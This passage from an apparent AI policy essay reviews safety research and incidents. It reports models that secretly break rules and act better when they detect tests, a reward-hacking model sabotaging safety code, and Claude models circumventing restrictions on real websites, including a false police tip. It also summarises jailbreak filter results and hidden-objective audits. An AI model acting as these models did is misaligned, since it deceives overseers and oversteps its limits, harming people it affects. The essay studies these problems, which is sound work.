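Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), where they estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

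A 42-day delay can shrink this much because it holds up only one part of one company's work. Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments and improve models they have already pretrained, and the chips meant for pretraining can do other jobs. Competitors continue at full speed. Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining supplies a fifth of a company's progress during those weeks and that the company supplies a third of the industry's. The industry then loses 42 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 2.8 days. On the same assumptions, a rule that delayed pretraining at every company would delay the industry by only about eight days. To delay it by the full 42 days, a rule would have to stop the other research as well.

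The estimate rests on the group's own model of AI progress, and the group has overestimated the pace before. The estimate also measures only time. If better security stops a foreign government from stealing a frontier model's weights, the delay could be worth far more than three days, because the theft would gain that government months. That benefit is hard to measure, and nobody outside the company can yet say how much its security has improved.

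Anthropic argued in February that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and later said that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front. The November delay is consistent with that view because it is shorter than the usual gap between rivals. It shows roughly how long a worried company thinks it can hold back by itself. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right about how long the slowdown must last, no company could achieve it alone, however sincere its leaders are.

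### What safety research can already do

Researchers have measured large reductions in some kinds of bad behaviour. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, tested filters that check both what a user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic later switched on filters of this kind. Of 10,000 generated attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help, 86 percent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The filters added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels.

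Filters stop people from misusing a model, but they do little about a model that misbehaves by itself. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against secret misconduct before acting. Across 26 tests designed to elicit such misconduct, how often the model secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent.

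However, the model often recognised that it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues showed that it behaved better when it thought it was in a test than when it didn't, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have since become more likely to notice tests.

Training can also fix behaviour in one setting and leave it unchanged in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12 percent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting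 worked better. This reduced the other misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, apparently because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being bad.

These results come from controlled tests, and models still act in unintended ways in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

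Anthropic judged the harm minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was sensible, but it contained the problem without solving it. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents, so the weakness is not limited to one developer's methods. The best-performing company in the July ratings still took two months to notice what its own model had done, which is a reason to doubt how much any developer can promise to report.

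### Looking inside the models

Inspectors would like to read a model's aims directly, because its behaviour may mislead them. Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how useful this is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This supports Seth and Sankarapu's complaint that testers have too little access, although the teams knew there was something to find.

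Researchers disagree about which tools to trust. For several years the leading method was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into thousands of features. It is based on the idea that single neurons are hard to read because each one mixes unrelated concepts. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that a much simpler detector was better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on them.

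In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the assumption that neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) independently found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this holds for the largest models, inspecting them could take far fewer resources.

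That would still be far from a safety guarantee. A plan to deceive could be spread over thousands of neurons that each do something harmless, so knowing what each neuron does might not reveal the plan. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also objected that "detection is not prevention". A developer that discovers a hidden aim still has to remove it or give up the model.

### A faster race

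Safety research has to be judged against the speed of AI progress, which has increased. In November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind's old framework gave a doubling as its example of dangerous acceleration, although it measured from an earlier period.

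The assessment is also an early trial of the outside evaluation that the White House Accord calls for. METR concluded that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which is the kind of error an evaluator should catch. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the public still has to take METR's word for the central finding. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

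Faster progress makes voluntary restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing firms advance at a speed of 1 while the safety threshold rises at 0.5. If the racing speed increases to 2 and safety research does not speed up, the difference between the two speeds grows from 0.5 to 1.5. A firm that advances only as fast as the safety threshold then gives up three times as much growth, so the hazard must be three times as high before the firm would choose to slow down.

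AI could speed up safety research too, and companies are counting on it, but there is reason to expect less help there. METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer can check whether the answer is right. A computer can't check in the same way whether a model is hiding its aims, so an AI that does safety research could make mistakes, or cheat, without anyone noticing. The Claude models that worked around restrictions did so in a setting where people were looking for misconduct.

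### Would funding research work better than regulating?

McGinnis's plan to fund safe AI research instead of regulating has never been properly tested, because companies paid for most of the research above and chose what to study. The results partly support his case. Without any treaty, researchers produced working filters and training methods that no regulator could have specified in advance, and other developers voluntarily copied some of them.

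The other half of his case, that research can replace rules, fares worse. A method protects only those who use it. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe:

| What happens | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | 22.6% |
| Three developers adopt a method that removes 90% of their risk | 11.1% |
| All five adopt that method | 2.5% |
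| A rule makes all five adopt a method that removes only 10% | 20.6% |

In the second row, the two developers who ignore the method cause almost all the remaining danger, so improving the method further would hardly help. The July ratings suggest that such uneven adoption is realistic, since grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− to F. Some developers won't pay for a filter that raises their product's running costs by a quarter, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filter off. Better methods can even lead careful developers to go faster, as they do in Gan's model.

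The last row shows the opposite problem, that a rule cannot require a method nobody has. Stelling and colleagues offer a way to tell the two problems apart. For risk governance, such as audits and board committees, a company that copied its peers' best provisions would score 75 percent, but the median company scores 20 percent. Good practices exist and most companies haven't adopted them, so a law could require them now. For analysing and measuring risk, even the combined best practices reach only 39 percent, probably because the methods don't exist yet. Among the measures for reducing risk, those against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6 percent. Anthropic, for example, promised an "affirmative case" that its future models would be safe but gave no plan for producing one.

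McGinnis has a good reply to supporters of worldwide regulation on loss of control, the danger that worries them most. No one knows how to prove that a superintelligent system would stay under control, so developers couldn't comply with a law that required such proof. But a rule could still forbid them to build the system until someone had learned how to prove it. Research grants can't make developers wait, though waiting would achieve little unless someone was doing the research.
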